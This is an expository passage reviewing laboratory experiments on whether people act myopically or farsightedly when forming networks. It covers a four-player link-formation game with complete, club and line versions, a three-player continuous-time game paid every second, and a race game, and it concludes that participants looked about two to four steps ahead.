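An experiment can test foresight only if myopic and farsighted people would behave differently in it. Ziegelmeyer and Pantz tested a model of research partnerships between firms and found general support for pairwise stability. However, Mantovani (2012) notes in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* that the pairwise stable networks in their design were also farsightedly stable. Groups that reached those networks may or may not have been looking ahead.

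Individual choices can provide more evidence than final networks. In *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh had groups of six form links by mutual consent. The groups tended to settle on a pairwise stable network when one existed and did not settle otherwise. Most choices were myopically rational. People departed from myopic play more often when they could reverse a move or would lose little by it, so these departures could reflect either foresight or low-risk experimentation.

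### Four players who start with no links

In *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) designed an experiment in which myopic and farsighted groups should behave differently from the start. Mantovani describes an earlier version of the study, with 288 students in 72 groups of four at the University of Milan-Bicocca.

Each group began with no links. At every stage, the computer picked a pair of players at random. They could form a link if both agreed, and either could cut an existing one. The game ended when none of the four players wanted further changes. After stage 25, each stage also had a 20% chance of ending the game. Each group played three times, and participants earned money only from the final network of each game, at 6 points to the euro. They earned €16.10 on average.

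With no links, everyone had 20 points. The first link reduced both of its players to 2, so myopic players would never form it. Farsighted players would accept the loss to reach a better network, which differed between three versions of the game:

| | Complete network | Club | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Farsighted prediction | Everyone linked | Three players linked to one another, one left out | All four in a line |
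| Points in that network | 40 each | 47 for members, 20 for the outsider | 48 at the ends, 26 in the middle |
| Games that ended there | About 70% by the third game | About 70% by the third game | About 20% |
| Games that ended with no links | Under 20% by the third game | Under 20% by the third game | About 50% |

Full myopia cannot explain the first two versions, and full foresight cannot explain the line. Unequal payoffs do not explain the difference, because payoffs in the club are at least as unequal as those in the line. The power of larger groups to object does not explain it either, because a coalition of three could improve on the club, but no coalition could improve on the line.

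Mantovani attributes the line's failure to a tempting move that takes only two steps. Suppose the line runs 1–2–3–4, so players 2 and 3 have 26 points each. Player 2 can cut the link with player 3, which leaves two separate pairs and gives every player 10 points. Players 1 and 4 would then gain by forming a link, which would give them 26 each. The new line would run 2–1–4–3, and player 2 would be at the end with 48.

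But the players in a separate pair can also cut their link, which takes both from 10 points to 26. The remaining pair then falls to 2 and has good reason to separate too. Groups in the line version passed through two separate pairs 21 times. Their next change was to cut a link about three quarters of the time, and to form a new line only about a quarter of the time.

The groups had less trouble forming a line than keeping it. They formed one 42 times but finished with one only 10 times. This counts against the idea that players failed because they could not agree on who should stand in the middle, since that disagreement should have kept them from forming a line at all. In the club version, groups reached the predicted network 55 times and finished there 29 times.

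Individual choices also suggest limited foresight. In the middle of the game, myopia accounted for a little over 60% of choices. Allowing for two-step chains added about 15 percentage points and three-step chains about 10 more, while longer chains added little. Some of this increase is automatic, because longer chains can justify more moves. But two-step foresight was the only level that helped explain choices in every version of a regression analysis. Mantovani concludes that people looked about two steps ahead.

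In *Myopic or farsighted?*, the first report on this project, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2011) reached a different conclusion. They had only the version with the complete network. They classified more than 70% of participants as farsighted and only 8% as myopic, and wrote that the results strongly rejected myopia. Unlike the line version, this one could not distinguish people who see the whole chain from people who see a few steps, because no farsighted objection leads away from the complete network.

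### Three players who earn money every second

In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' design, every network that farsighted theory predicts is also pairwise stable, so myopic players who reached it would also stay. *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games* (Teteryatnikova and Tremewan, 2019) tested networks that only farsighted players should want to keep.

They ran eight sessions in Vienna with 18 participants each, four sessions for each of two games. Groups of three could form and cut links at any time during a 30-second round, and they earned points every second. Each participant played 20 rounds with changing partners and random starting networks, and one round counted for payment, at 45 points to the euro. The two games differed only in the payoffs with two links:

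| Links | Points per second, Game I | Lasted another second | Points per second, Game II | Lasted another second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 for the linked pair, 6 for the third player | 68% | 30 for the linked pair, 6 for the third player | 89% |
| Two | 32 in the middle, 17 for the others | 45% | 18 in the middle, 24 for the others | 52% |
| Three | 22 each | 92% | 22 each | 79% |

Game I has the same structure as the co-author example, so a myopic player in an exclusive pair would add a second link and a farsighted player would not. Exclusive pairs lasted another second 68% of the time, so players often chose not to add the link. This figure rose with practice, from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten.

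In Game II, exclusive pairs are stable even for myopic players, and the complete network is a test of caution. A player who cuts one link gets 24 instead of 22, but the player left in the middle gets only 18 and wants to cut a link too. The first player ends up with 30 if the middle player cuts the link to the third player, and with 6 if the middle player cuts the link to the first. Players hoping for 30 would therefore leave the complete network, while those who fear getting 6 would stay, as in Chwe's largest consistent set. Groups in the complete network were still in it a second later 79% of the time. Their caution was also justified, because when groups went from three links to one, the player who had cut the first link gained in only 45% of cases.

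Teteryatnikova and Tremewan compared the two games and found that being complete did not make a network more stable than the stability theories predicted. This suggests that equal payoffs don't explain why the complete network lasted.

Which theory fits best depends on how strictly stability is defined. If a network counts as stable when it has more than a 50% chance of surviving another second, two of the cautious farsighted theories identify exactly the stable networks. If the required chance is between about 70% and 84%, the myopic theory does. The farsighted theories therefore helped to predict which networks could last, but the networks that lasted best were also stable under the myopic theory.

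This experiment cannot show how many steps ahead people look, because its stable networks are at most two steps apart. Its payments also don't match most farsighted theories, which assume that people count only the final outcome. In the four-player experiment, falling from 20 points to 2 cost nothing if the group recovered before the end. If players had been paid every second, the same fall would have cost them money, and fewer groups might have left the empty network. We cannot test this by comparing the two experiments, because they also differ in the number of players, the order of moves and the amount of practice.

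Regular payments do not eliminate foresight, however. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan report that Van Dolder and Buskens also paid participants at regular intervals in a 2014 experiment. The groups in that experiment often left a myopically stable network when they could eventually reach a more efficient one.

### Evidence from bargaining and simpler games

In a game with repeated payments, players can also sustain an agreement by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan show that such threats could support any possible network in equilibrium for at least 29 of the 30 seconds. Nash and colleagues had the same problem in a 2012 experiment on repeated bargaining among several people, where almost any outcome could be an equilibrium, and they too used cooperative theories to make predictions. The network experiments do not test how coalitions divide what they earn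 or whether a coalition can control an outsider's share, because each network fixes everyone's payoff.

Mantovani measured foresight more directly in a race game. Two players take turns adding to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins a prize. A player who reasons backward from the target can find the right moves from the start. In one version, Mantovani added a smaller prize, at an earlier number, that players following the winning strategy would pass up. Most players worked out how to win the small prize before they worked out how to win the large one, and only a few played close to the winning strategy throughout.

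Mantovani estimates that most people look two to four steps ahead across this experiment, the network experiment and a third with a different game. Foresight in the race game differs from the foresight behind a farsighted objection, because a player in the race game works out the best reply at each later turn, which a farsighted objection does not require.
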